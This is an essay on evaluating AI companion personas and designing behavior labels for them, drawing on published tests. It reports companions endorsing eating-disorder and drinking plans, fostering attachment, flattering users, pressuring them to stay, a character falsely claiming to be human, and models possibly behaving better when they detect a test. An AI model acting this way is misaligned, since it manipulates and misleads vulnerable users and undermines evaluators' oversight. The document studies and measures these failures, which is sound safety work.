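A handful of scenarios written by one person will reflect whatever that person worries about. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated its scenarios more systematically. It started with 13 categories of harm from earlier research on Replika and used a model to split them into 135 specific behaviors. Another model combined attributes such as age, mood and money problems into 39,000 imaginary users, and discarded contradictory ones such as a married schoolchild. For each category, *CompanionSafe* drew 100 of the remaining users at random, and a model gave each one a suitable companion and a reason to talk to it. This produced 1,300 scenarios.

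Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the harmful behavior. Ten models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, each played the companion. On average, the companions failed in 9.8% of single-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. Only 16% of the failures in seven-turn conversations began with the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed most of them.

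The increase could occur even if the models did not get worse as the conversations went on. If a companion had a 9.8% chance of failing at every turn, it would fail at least once in 51% of seven-turn conversations (1 − 0.902⁷ ≈ 0.51). The actual figure is much lower, probably because some scenarios provoked failures easily and others hardly ever did. A failure rate means little unless the provider also states how long the conversations were.

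An average across behaviors can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate of the ten models, at 3.8%, but it failed in 27% of conversations about infidelity.

The differences between scenarios can be even larger. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the live Replika app. Its nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or a misogynistic "incel" outlook, and a clinical psychologist reviewed their descriptions. Companion apps can treat new accounts differently, so each simulated user first had 40 ordinary exchanges with its companion about topics like family and hobbies.

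An AI grader judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. The rate was zero in all four scenarios about anxiety, 48.6% in risky sexual roleplay and 62.5% when a user with an eating disorder talked about making up for having eaten. When a user described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika answered, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored the user, while 1.4% rejected something or set a boundary. Most supportive replies were harmless, but when users said they intended to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In the same scenarios, 35.7% of Character.AI's replies were harmful.

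We can't tell from these figures how much the persona contributed, because Juneja and Lomidze had no version of either app without a persona. A much larger comparison has the same problem. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 provocative questions to characters on 16 platforms. The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of them on average, compared with 17.7% for general models. But the platforms often use their own models, so the gap could come from the models, the characters' descriptions or weaker filters.

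*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a proper control, though to study a different question, whether general assistants reinforce a user's growing attachment. A model played four users, including a computer science student with a homework question and a recently widowed man making small talk. Over up to 12 turns, the user began to treat the assistant as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the same four users did none of these things.

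The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models and scored each reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models scored significantly higher than in the control conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average score across all conversations, at 0.14, and an older, fast version of Grok had the highest, at 0.99. One reply from a Grok model was, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Models from the same provider tended to have similar scores whatever their size, which suggests that the provider's training choices matter more than size.

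Singh and colleagues changed the user and kept the assistant the same. A test of a preset should instead keep the users and scenarios the same and switch the assistant between the preset and the default. Fixed user messages make the comparison exact, but by the third or fourth turn they may no longer fit what the persona has said. A simulated user that responds to each reply sounds more natural, but the two conversations soon diverge. A provider could use both methods and check that the results agree.

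### Checking the graders

People cannot read tens of thousands of conversations, so nearly all these researchers relied on AI graders. Liao and colleagues' grader, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed almost perfectly with human labels when it was told which behavior to look for in each conversation (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). When they gave the same model a list of all 13 kinds of harm and asked whether the latest reply in a conversation was safe, its answers matched only 72% of the labels, even though those labels came from its own earlier verdicts. The tasks differed in other ways too, but graders probably do better with one specific question.

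Real conversations may be harder to grade than simulated ones. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models had to sort each conversation into one of eight kinds of harm or none. The best model was right about 86% of the time and the worst 26%. Manipulation was the hardest category. Even the most precise model was wrong on about a quarter of the conversations it flagged as manipulative. The models wrongly flagged anywhere from 3% to 90% of the harmless conversations.

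The false alarms look worse than they would in ordinary use because a conversation entered the dataset only if at least four of six screening models had classified it as unsafe. The harmless conversations were therefore unusually easy to mistake for unsafe ones. But the human annotator decided the final labels after seeing the models' answers, which probably made the models look more accurate.

The choice of categories matters as much as the choice of grader. Ren and colleagues counted sexual remarks as harmful whether the user had asked the companion to stop or was enjoying them. An adult who had chosen a romantic companion would hardly consider remarks they enjoyed a failure.

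Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 exchanges by hand and found that their grader was right 86.8% of the time. But it had called only 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. If that share is about right and the checked exchanges were typical, a grader that called every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. A provider therefore needs two figures: the share of real failures that the grader catches (*c*) and the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags (*f*). If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader will report

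*r* = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that the true rate is 5%, and that the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations. It will report 14%, nearly three times the truth. If people grade a random sample to estimate *c* and *f*, the provider can solve for the true rate:

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

This is the best answer to doubts about AI graders, but it works only if the human sample contains enough real failures to estimate *c* and the people agree with each other. The provider should also estimate *c* and *f* separately for each persona, because a grader might mistake Cynical's sarcasm for hostility while grading the default correctly.

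Results can depend heavily on the grader. Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each score every reply from eight models. Both graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude's scores and only 2.4 times in GPT's. In 24 comparisons testing whether one kind of pressure raised a model's score, there was a significant increase in 22 using Claude's scores and in 12 using GPT's. In seven comparisons, the score rose with one grader and fell with the other.

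The main reason was that Claude gave the lowest score, 0, to 52% of replies, while GPT gave it to only 9%. GPT scored many distant replies as neutral, which limited how much the control conversations could differ from the others. Both graders ranked the models in almost the same order, which suggests that the two Claude models' ratings as the least reinforcing were not due to favoritism by the Claude grader. A provider could therefore be fairly confident that one persona was worse than another but unsure by how much.

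### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that Juno says goodbye politely in all of its test conversations. This does not prove that it never sulks. If its true rate of sulking is *p*, the chance of seeing no sulking in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a companion chatbot that users say goodbye to a million times a day would give 10,000 sulky replies daily. The provider would need 3,000 conversations without a failure to lower that upper limit to 0.1%.

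Comparing two personas takes more conversations than most people would guess. The usual formula for the number needed per persona is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, a provider needs about 435 conversations with each persona. Telling 5% from 15% takes only about 140, but telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

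Using the same scenarios for both personas can make the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a provider runs 435 scenarios with both Friendly and the default, and only Friendly fails in 30 of them while only the default fails in 10. Chance would split those 40 scenarios this unevenly only about 0.2% of the time.

All these calculations assume that the conversations are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. If Juno sulks whenever a user mentions going out with friends, ten runs of that scenario will produce about ten failures, while ten runs of a scenario that doesn't provoke sulking will produce none. In both cases, the tester learns a lot about one situation and very little about the rest.

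Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If a test contains *m* runs of each scenario, then

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). With 30 scenarios, ten runs of each and a ρ of 0.3, 300 conversations are worth only about 81. If none of them contained a failure, the upper bound would be about 3.7% instead of 1%. Changing a name or a few words in a scenario does not help much, because the persona will probably respond to the new version in the same way. New situations are worth more than new runs.

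Replika's rate of 62.5% harmful replies in one eating disorder scenario is equivalent to 20 out of 32, and the design implies that all 32 came from two conversations, one with a male simulated user and one with a female one. Once Replika had endorsed a plan to skip meals, its next reply was likely to be consistent with that endorsement. Replika probably did handle anxiety better than eating disorders, because the gap is so large, but a third conversation could have changed the 62.5% considerably.

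Results for one character are also a poor basis for predicting another's behavior. Wei and colleagues gave each character 50 questions. On all 16 platforms, the scores differed significantly from the binomial distribution expected if every character on a platform were equally safe. A platform's average is therefore not a reliable estimate of a particular character's score. A character's own score is also imprecise, because with 50 questions, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

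Characters' profiles partly predicted how safe they were. Characters who were villains or members of criminal groups were over 15 points less safe than their platform's average, and a model using features such as occupation and personality identified the less safe characters fairly well. A platform with millions of characters could use such a model to decide which ones to test first.

Testing ChatGPT's seven styles for six behaviors would take about 18,000 conversations, at 435 for each combination of style and behavior. That is a large but manageable number, since Liao and colleagues attempted 52,000.

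### Two tests of how chatbots treat children

What a test can prove depends heavily on its design. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes a 2025 test in which adult researchers used Character.AI accounts registered to children. They invented five children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten popular characters that might appeal to each child. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, then continued for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions of their own.

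In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

A persona label would need to cover several of the observed behaviors. A dermatologist character gave a 13-year-old medical advice and then said it was a real human. When researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages prompting them to return.

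ParentsTogether Action does not give the total number of replies, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 669. The group also chose the most responsive characters for the longer conversations, sometimes raised sensitive topics itself, and did not repeat the conversations from adult accounts. A few transcripts of adult characters making sexual advances to a 12-year-old are still enough to refute any claim that Character.AI was suitable for teenagers, but the test is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary teenager would have had the same experience.

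*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports a narrower, more controlled test of whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity block children under 13, whom the providers' policies generally exclude. A program controlling a computer's mouse and keyboard typed messages such as "i am 9 years old" into each chatbot. It then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age and, finally, to write a short poem about dogs, to check whether the user could still get a reply. The program ran every sequence of messages three times, for 1,050 chats in total.

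When a simulated child stated an age, birthday or school grade in a short chat, the chatbots estimated an age under 13 in 93% of cases, compared with 19% when the only clue was a subject like a cartoon or a sum. No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with a simulated child. In two chats, they suggested involving a trusted adult. Two people independently labelled a third of the data with very high agreement, and an AI grader matched their final labels 94% of the time.

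A chatbot can act on a user's age only if it has recognized the user as a child, so the blocking rate should be calculated from the roughly 400 chats where that happened, not all 720. With no blocks in 400 independent chats, the upper bound on that rate would be about 0.75%. These chats were not independent, because they came from only 48 sequences of messages, each run three times on each of five chatbots. The upper bound is therefore higher, but still low enough to conclude that these chatbots did not routinely block children they had recognized. The researchers used the chatbots without logging in, so the result does not cover protections that providers apply only to accounts.

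This test was easier to design than a test of companionship would be, because a policy defined what should happen and anyone could see whether it had. Most claims about personas are not specific enough to test this way, so a provider would have to write the standard first.

### Asking the persona about itself

Models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behavior poorly, although giving a persona a questionnaire takes far less computation than running thousands of conversations. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models produce coherent personality profiles that do not predict their choices in behavioral tasks.

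*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios in which a model had to act on them, and tested 25 models on four traits. The models' questionnaire scores often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in the scenarios. This is stronger evidence than comparing questionnaire scores with behavior on unrelated tasks, because each scenario closely matched a statement the model had rated.

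*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that models' answers to questionnaires about themselves can predict their behavior under some conditions. Most earlier studies used the Big Five, a set of broad traits such as agreeableness, which has limited power to predict behavior in the first place. The paper also examines what happens when the questions become broader, the test takes place in a separate session, or the model adopts a persona.

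Asking Juno whether it would try to stop a user from leaving might be more informative than asking how agreeable it is. But a persona's answer may just repeat its instructions. If the system prompt calls a persona honest, the persona will probably say it is honest, and a user could have learned that from the description.

### Reading traits from a model's activations

Another way to avoid grading every reply is to examine the model's internal activations. Karny and colleagues used persona vectors to score system prompts that people had written. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the version that Anthropic's researchers developed, which needs only a trait's name and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery".

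A language model turns a description of a trait into pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. As in Karny and colleagues' experiment, the trait's vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

The prompts do not always have the intended effect, so some researchers check the replies first. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) examined altruism in a small open model. A second model rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a pair only if the first reply scored at least 50 and the second scored less.

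The model's score on the vector at the end of the user's message predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. Researchers can also add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. With a vector for "evil", a small multiple makes the advice slightly less ethical, and a larger one makes the model suggest manipulation and deception. This is evidence that the vector influences the behavior and isn't just correlated with it.

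A provider could use persona vectors to monitor far more conversations than it could grade. If Friendly's sycophancy score jumped after an update, the provider would know to run the full test again. It could also have people read the conversations with the highest scores.

The scores cannot replace the test, though, because a user cannot tell from a high sycophancy score how often the persona will endorse a false belief. Karny and colleagues validated their scores against the level of each trait that a model had written into sample prompts, not against the replies to those prompts. Outsiders also cannot compute the scores for a commercial chatbot unless the provider gives them access to its activations.

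### Whether test results apply to ordinary use

Most of these tests use deliberately extreme scenarios. Liao and colleagues chose the model that played their users partly because it provoked the most failures. Juneja and Lomidze studied only people at high risk. A companion that fails in 28% of such conversations may fail in a much smaller share of ordinary ones, so a label that printed the 28% without explanation would lead people to overestimate the risk, whereas "Friendly" leads them to underestimate it.

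The measured rate of a behavior can be accurate for a stated situation even if that situation is rare. Users who talk to a companion about self-harm badly need to know how it responds, even though other users don't. A provider could also estimate an overall rate by weighting each scenario by how often it occurs in real conversations. Providers have the records needed for this, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on conversations that users choose to post.

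A model simulating a user may not write as a lonely or angry person would. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution about using simulated users to evaluate chatbots, because researchers have found flaws in simulated participants in social science. A provider could have people act out a few hundred of the same scenarios and compare the failure rates. If the rates were similar, it could use simulated users for the remaining scenarios.

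Neither method easily reproduces a long relationship. Singh and colleagues point out that in documented cases of harm, people often talked to a chatbot every day for months, while the simulated users in their study went from small talk to devotion within 12 turns. They think their results probably understate the problem. But a model might resist such a sudden declaration of love more or less readily than a slow one, and only longer tests could settle this.

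Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any of their eight models suspected a test. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Liao and colleagues hid the target behavior and the grading criteria from the companion, but it could still have noticed that the conversation was strange.

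Testers can make a test harder to detect by using the live app through an ordinary account, as Juneja and Lomidze did, and by starting with everyday conversation. To measure the effect of detection, a provider could write each scenario in two versions, one as natural as possible and one that looks obviously like a test. If Juno sulked at 8% of natural goodbyes and 1% of artificial ones, the provider would know that its behavior depended on signs of a test. Even the 8% might be too low, because the natural version could contain signs that the testers had missed. Equal rates would be more encouraging, but the provider would also need to find the same failures about as often in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

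## What a persona label should show and how to test it

A provider that has measured how often a persona goes along with false beliefs still has to present the result so that people will read it and interpret it correctly. Researchers have tested many labels for privacy and for the security of household devices, and a few for AI. In several of these experiments, people liked one label but learned more from another.

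### What readers can predict from each format

| Format | What a reader can predict | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | The general tone | How often the persona does anything, and side effects such as extra errors |
| Age category | Whether the rater considers the persona suitable for a child of a given age | The reason for the age, and most of what an adult would want to know |
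| Content descriptors | The kinds of content to expect | How often the content appears, what prompts it, and behavior such as sulking |
| Sample conversations | Style, length and the sort of answer the persona can give | Frequency, and any situation the maker left out |
| Measured rates beside the default's | How often a behavior occurs in the tested situations, and how much of it comes from the preset | Tone, untested situations, and differences between situations that share an average |

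Sample replies chosen by a persona's maker are good evidence of its style but poor evidence of anything else. None of the nine prompts on OpenAI's help page comes from a user who states a false belief, so readers cannot learn from the samples whether Friendly would correct one. Adding such a prompt would not help much. If a persona corrects mistaken users 70% of the time, its maker can choose a genuine reply that corrects the user, and a critic can choose one that gives in.

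Choosing the sample conversations at random would make them more informative, at least about common behavior. If a behavior occurs in 30% of conversations, the chance that none of nine random ones would show it is only about 4% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If it occurs in 5%, the chance is about 63%.

A persona label should show each measured rate next to the default's rate. "Twice as many errors as the default" could mean 2% instead of 1%, or 40% instead of 20%. Rates also leave out what a persona is like to talk to. Some people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI models, doubted that metrics could capture the "real experience" of using a model. A persona label should therefore also include a short description and some samples.

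Asking the persona to write its own label would be easy but nearly useless. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how they would behave in a described situation with their actual behavior. The correlation was 0.04, close to zero.

The closest thing to a measured label already in use covers whole models instead of personas. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and published the results as "AI Nutrition Labels". In conversations that tested for a desirable behavior, the models showed it 68.7% of the time. In the rest, which tested for a harmful behavior, they avoided it 53.1% of the time. The labels break these averages down by subject. On physical health, the models showed the desirable behavior 72.9% of the time but avoided the harmful behavior,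 such as offering a diagnosis, only 34.9% of the time, a difference that a single health score would not show. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the models would probably do better in ordinary conversations.

### Detail and attention

In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (2024), Caven, Zhang and colleagues tested how much label detail people can use. They asked 500 Americans to pick the most secure light bulb, camera and thermostat from four of each, once with each of four label designs.

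| Design | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of one to five locks | 88% | 19.0 seconds |
| A nutrition-style list of security and privacy facts | 52% | 47.9 seconds |
| A shield, from bronze to diamond | 46% | 19.8 seconds |
| A seal of approval | 21% | 22.3 seconds |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the seal did not help. The researchers designed the lock rating themselves, and the task suited it because a single grade is enough to identify the most secure device. Personas have no such scale. One adult wants a companion that flirts and another wants to avoid it, and a five-star score would combine flirting with factual errors. The experiment supports making each row of a label easy to compare more than it supports giving a persona an overall grade.

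Two of the designs had a QR code that led to a fuller label. Participants saw these codes 12,000 times in all, 24 times each, and the researchers recorded 42 visits to the linked pages. People buying a real camera might be more curious, but the number is so low that a provider should expect almost nobody to open a fuller label.

In an older experiment, people answered a question correctly far less often when the answer was in that second layer. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave 749 internet users a privacy policy in one of three formats (the company's full text, a standardized report, or a one-screen summary linked to the full text). They then asked whether the company offered a web form for leaving its email list. With one company's summary, which explained how to opt out, 92% answered correctly, compared with 18% for another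 company's summary, which made readers follow a link to find out.

On a harder question, about telemarketing, 28% of people with a summary answered correctly, compared with 39% with the full text and 61% with the standardized report. Guessing would have given 33%. The people with summaries still found their format the easiest to understand.

These results support a short label with a fuller version available, provided that the short one is enough by itself. Researchers, journalists and unusually careful users will read the full version and can warn others about what it contains, but everyone else will see only the short one.

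The best length for the first layer is less clear. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a test in which non-experts found long descriptions of AI models harder to understand than a short version. But in *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, 518 buyers of connected devices preferred the two more detailed of three labels and used them correctly. In *Ask the Consumers* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a medium label worked as well as a full one, although the 60 participants wanted more information. A study that small could have missed a modest difference.

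Cutting what people already know does not necessarily improve a label. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Gluck, Schaub and colleagues removed practices that most users expected from privacy notices for fitness trackers. Readers sometimes became less aware of the missing practices and no more aware of the remaining ones. A label for the Friendly preset should therefore probably mention that it is chatty, even though most people would guess it.

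Providers should not be allowed to leave out rows that make them look bad. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, 2024) reports that buyers preferred a device with no label to one whose label disclosed bad practices, because they did not assume the worst about the unlabelled one. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) similarly reports that security labels made people more likely to choose a device, unless the label implied weak security.

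Every persona's label should have the same rows, including those with nothing to report. Apple's privacy labels omit a category if the app collects no data in it, while Google's state that the app collects none. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Juneja and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 24 phone users, found that people noticed the explicit statement more readily. Most of those who saw Google's labels also missed important details because they did not tap the labels to expand them.

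A provider could decide which rows go in the first layer by copying the method of *Ask the Experts* (2020). The study questioned 22 privacy and security specialists over three rounds about which facts buyers of connected devices most needed, and interviewed 15 consumers. It then put the most important facts on the package and the rest online. For personas, the panel should include people who use companion chatbots, since they know which surprises matter.

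### Warnings on chatbots

Most experiments on AI labels have tested notices that are the same for every product, and the results are mostly discouraging. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make messages less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found few effects other than lower perceived accuracy.

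Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a prominent "AI-generated" label with one that also quoted the chatbot's instructions. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. On a 100-point scale, participants moved 12.6 points towards the policy without a label, 13.1 points with the "AI-generated" label, and 6.3 points when the label also quoted the instructions.

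The likely reason is that the first label told participants nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, but they did not know what it was trying to do. This is encouraging for behavioral labels, which would also tell people something they could not have guessed.

A warning about sycophancy had less effect in an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a version of GPT-4o about a personal conflict they had been in, and the chatbot always took their side. People who saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner. But they were not significantly less convinced that they had been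 right, nor significantly more willing to make amends.

The researchers conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, but their results are consistent with a small benefit. The two sycophancy warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 to 0.18 by which they reduced trust. The margins of error include reductions of up to about 0.20, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect worth finding. A warning that stated how often the chatbot sided with mistaken users might have had more effect, but the researchers did not test one.

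### A specimen label

The label below is for a preset called Friendly. The preset, its provider and all the figures are invented. The first layer would appear in the menu beside the preset's name, under the line "Warm and chatty. Agrees with mistaken users more often than the default does."

| In chats where this could happen | Friendly | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along with you when you are wrong | 30 in 100 | 18 in 100 |
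| Gets a fact wrong | 14 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Responds badly when you are in distress | 6 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Pressures you to stay when you say goodbye | None in 600 | None in 600 |
| Flirts without being asked | Not tested | Not tested |

The second layer would be one tap away.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.2, with the Friendly instructions of 2 November 2026 |
| Test date | 9 to 13 November 2026 |
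| Conditions | 600 different situations per behavior, each run once with Friendly and once with the default; eight user messages per chat; simulated adults writing in English; memory and custom instructions off |
| Grading | By an AI grader, corrected using 400 chats that people also graded |
| 95% ranges, Friendly and default | Going along: 26–34% and 15–21%. Factual errors: 11–17% and 7–11%. Distress: 4–8% and 3–7%. Pressure to stay: up to 0.5% for both |
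| Known limits | No tests of longer chats, other languages, users under 18 or other settings. Simulated users may differ from real ones. The ranges do not include uncertainty about the grading |
| Samples | Ten transcripts per behavior, chosen at random |

Without the heading of the first column, readers might think that Friendly goes along with a false belief in 30% of all chats. The difference between 6 and 5 in 100 for distress could easily be chance, so the provider should not advertise it as a finding.

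Personas can drift, so rates measured in eight-message chats may not hold for someone who talks to Friendly all evening. Writing "Not tested" in the last row of the label's first layer is unflattering, but it is more useful than leaving the subject out, as OpenAI's page does with flirting.

### Testing whether readers predict better

A provider could test this label with a randomized experiment. Testers would recruit 900 adults who have never used Friendly and divide them at random into three groups. One group would see only the name, another the maker's description, and the third the measured label. Everyone would then read the same 30 situations, none of which the provider used to produce the label. In one of them, a user insists that antibiotics cure colds and objects when the chatbot disagrees. Participants would estimate how many times out of 100 Friendly would give in. The testers would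 run each situation a few hundred times to measure the actual rate.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between an estimate and what happened, counting 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it did not. If a reader's estimate is *p* and the true rate is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Lower scores are better. The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the persona's own variability and would remain even if the reader knew the true rate. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the reader's error. Readers get their best expected score by giving their honest estimate.

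Suppose that Friendly gives in to the user with the cold in 30% of chats. A reader who guessed 10% from the name would score 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% to every question, since that scores 0.25 whatever the true rates are. A reader of the measured label who guessed 28% would score 0.0004 + 0.21, or about 0.21. The two totals look similar because 0.21 of each is unavoidable, so the testers should also report the readers' errors separately, which would show that the first reader's error is 100 times the second's.

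The testers should score each reader's guess separately, then average the scores. If the correct answer is 30%, and half the readers guess 0% while the other half guess 60%, their average guess is exactly right even though every reader is wrong by 30 percentage points.

Readers of the measured label might repeat the printed 30% for every situation in which the user is wrong. The testers should calculate how well that rule would have done. If the rule predicts badly, the average does not carry over to new situations, and the provider may need separate rows for different kinds of belief, such as medical and personal ones. If the rule predicts well but the readers do not, the label's wording or layout is at fault.

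The group that sees only the name is necessary for a similar reason. *Strangers to Themselves* argues that a model's apparent knowledge of itself may be general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Human readers have some of that knowledge too, so the label's effect is only the improvement over what they could guess from the name. The experiment should also include a few presets that behave just like the default, so that readers can't do well by assuming that every preset makes things worse.

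The Brier score is a poor measure for rare behavior. If a companion encourages self-harm in 1% of the relevant chats, a reader who guesses 0% has a squared error of only 0.0001, despite badly misjudging the companion. For such behavior, testers could ask readers to choose between ranges, such as "less than 1 in 1,000" and "more than 1 in 200", and count the correct choices.

People in experiments also read labels more carefully than people choosing a chatbot do. The testers could repeat the experiment with the label in an ordinary menu and ask participants to pick a preset for a task before asking for predictions. Recording who opened the second layer would show how much the result depended on it.

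A satisfaction survey would be cheaper, but it could favor the wrong label. McDonald and colleagues' readers found the summaries easiest but learned the least from them about telemarketing. In Caven and colleagues' security experiment, the nutrition-style list made participants more confident in their choices, but they were right only about half the time. Parents approved of film ratings, but that was weak evidence that they understood them.

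Trust is no better as a measure, because a good label for an unreliable persona should reduce it. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) quotes earlier research in which users assumed that someone verified privacy labels, although many of those in app stores are false. If a provider changed the figure on Friendly's label from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100, readers might well report more satisfaction and trust, but their predictions would get worse, and the experiment would detect that.

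A label should be judged by how well it helps people predict a persona's behavior, even though better predictions do not guarantee better choices or protection from harm. The sycophancy experiment shows that people can know about a fault and still be influenced by it. But a test based on choices would require the testers to decide which choice is right. Some adults will read that Friendly often goes along with mistaken users and, knowing what they will get, pick it anyway because they want to be agreed with.

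## Who could certify a persona and keep its label true

Readers can predict Friendly's behavior from its label only if the figures are right and still apply. In certification, a body other than the maker states that a product meets a published standard. The body could be an industry board, an independent tester or a public authority. A maker can also vouch for its own label, which is cheaper but isn't certification by this definition.

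### Four ways to vouch for a label

| Who vouches | Who pays | What they can see | Who can withdraw the label | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | The maker | Everything, including the system prompt and real chats | The maker, unless a regulator or app store steps in | Flattering tests and vague words |
| An industry board | Makers, through fees | What makers submit, plus spot checks | The board, which may also fine makers | It misses what makers leave out |
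| An independent tester | Makers or donors | Everything if the maker cooperates, otherwise only the public app | The tester, but only its own seal | Paying clients can find a softer tester, and unpaid tests go out of date |
| A public authority | Taxpayers or makers | Whatever the law entitles it to see | The authority, sometimes with penalties | Delay, politics and limits on compulsory speech |

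A persona's maker knows the most about it but also has the strongest reason to withhold what it knows. Outsiders are freer to publish what they find, though they have less access. Common Sense Media tested Grok through ordinary accounts, so it did not need to ask xAI, and xAI could not stop it from publishing the results. But it could not see the system prompts or make xAI change anything, and its assessment covers Grok only up to 22 January 2026.

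An industry board is somewhere between the two. Publishers accept the ESRB's fines partly because shops want rated games. A board for chatbots would need similar support from Apple and Google, which could refuse to list unlabelled companion chatbots. The nearest existing equivalent is the International Age Rating Coalition, but it relies on developers' answers to a questionnaire and rates whole apps rather than individual personas.

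### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and the sites displayed its seal to reassure visitors. A researcher accused it of certifying the wrong sites, and the FTC later accused it of failing to recheck sites it had certified.

Edelman argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that certifiers checked sites so little that their seals attracted the sites with the most to hide. Edelman looked up more than 500,000 popular websites, from an internet provider's list, in the data of SiteAdvisor, a service that rated websites' safety. Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. Edelman did not find the same problem with BBBOnline, a rival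 seal with somewhat stricter requirements.

These percentages imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. This ratio has two parts. Let *a* be how many times likelier the maker of a bad product is to apply for a seal than the maker of a good one. Let *t* be the chance that a bad applicant passes, divided by the chance that a good one does. A bad product is then

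*a* × *t*

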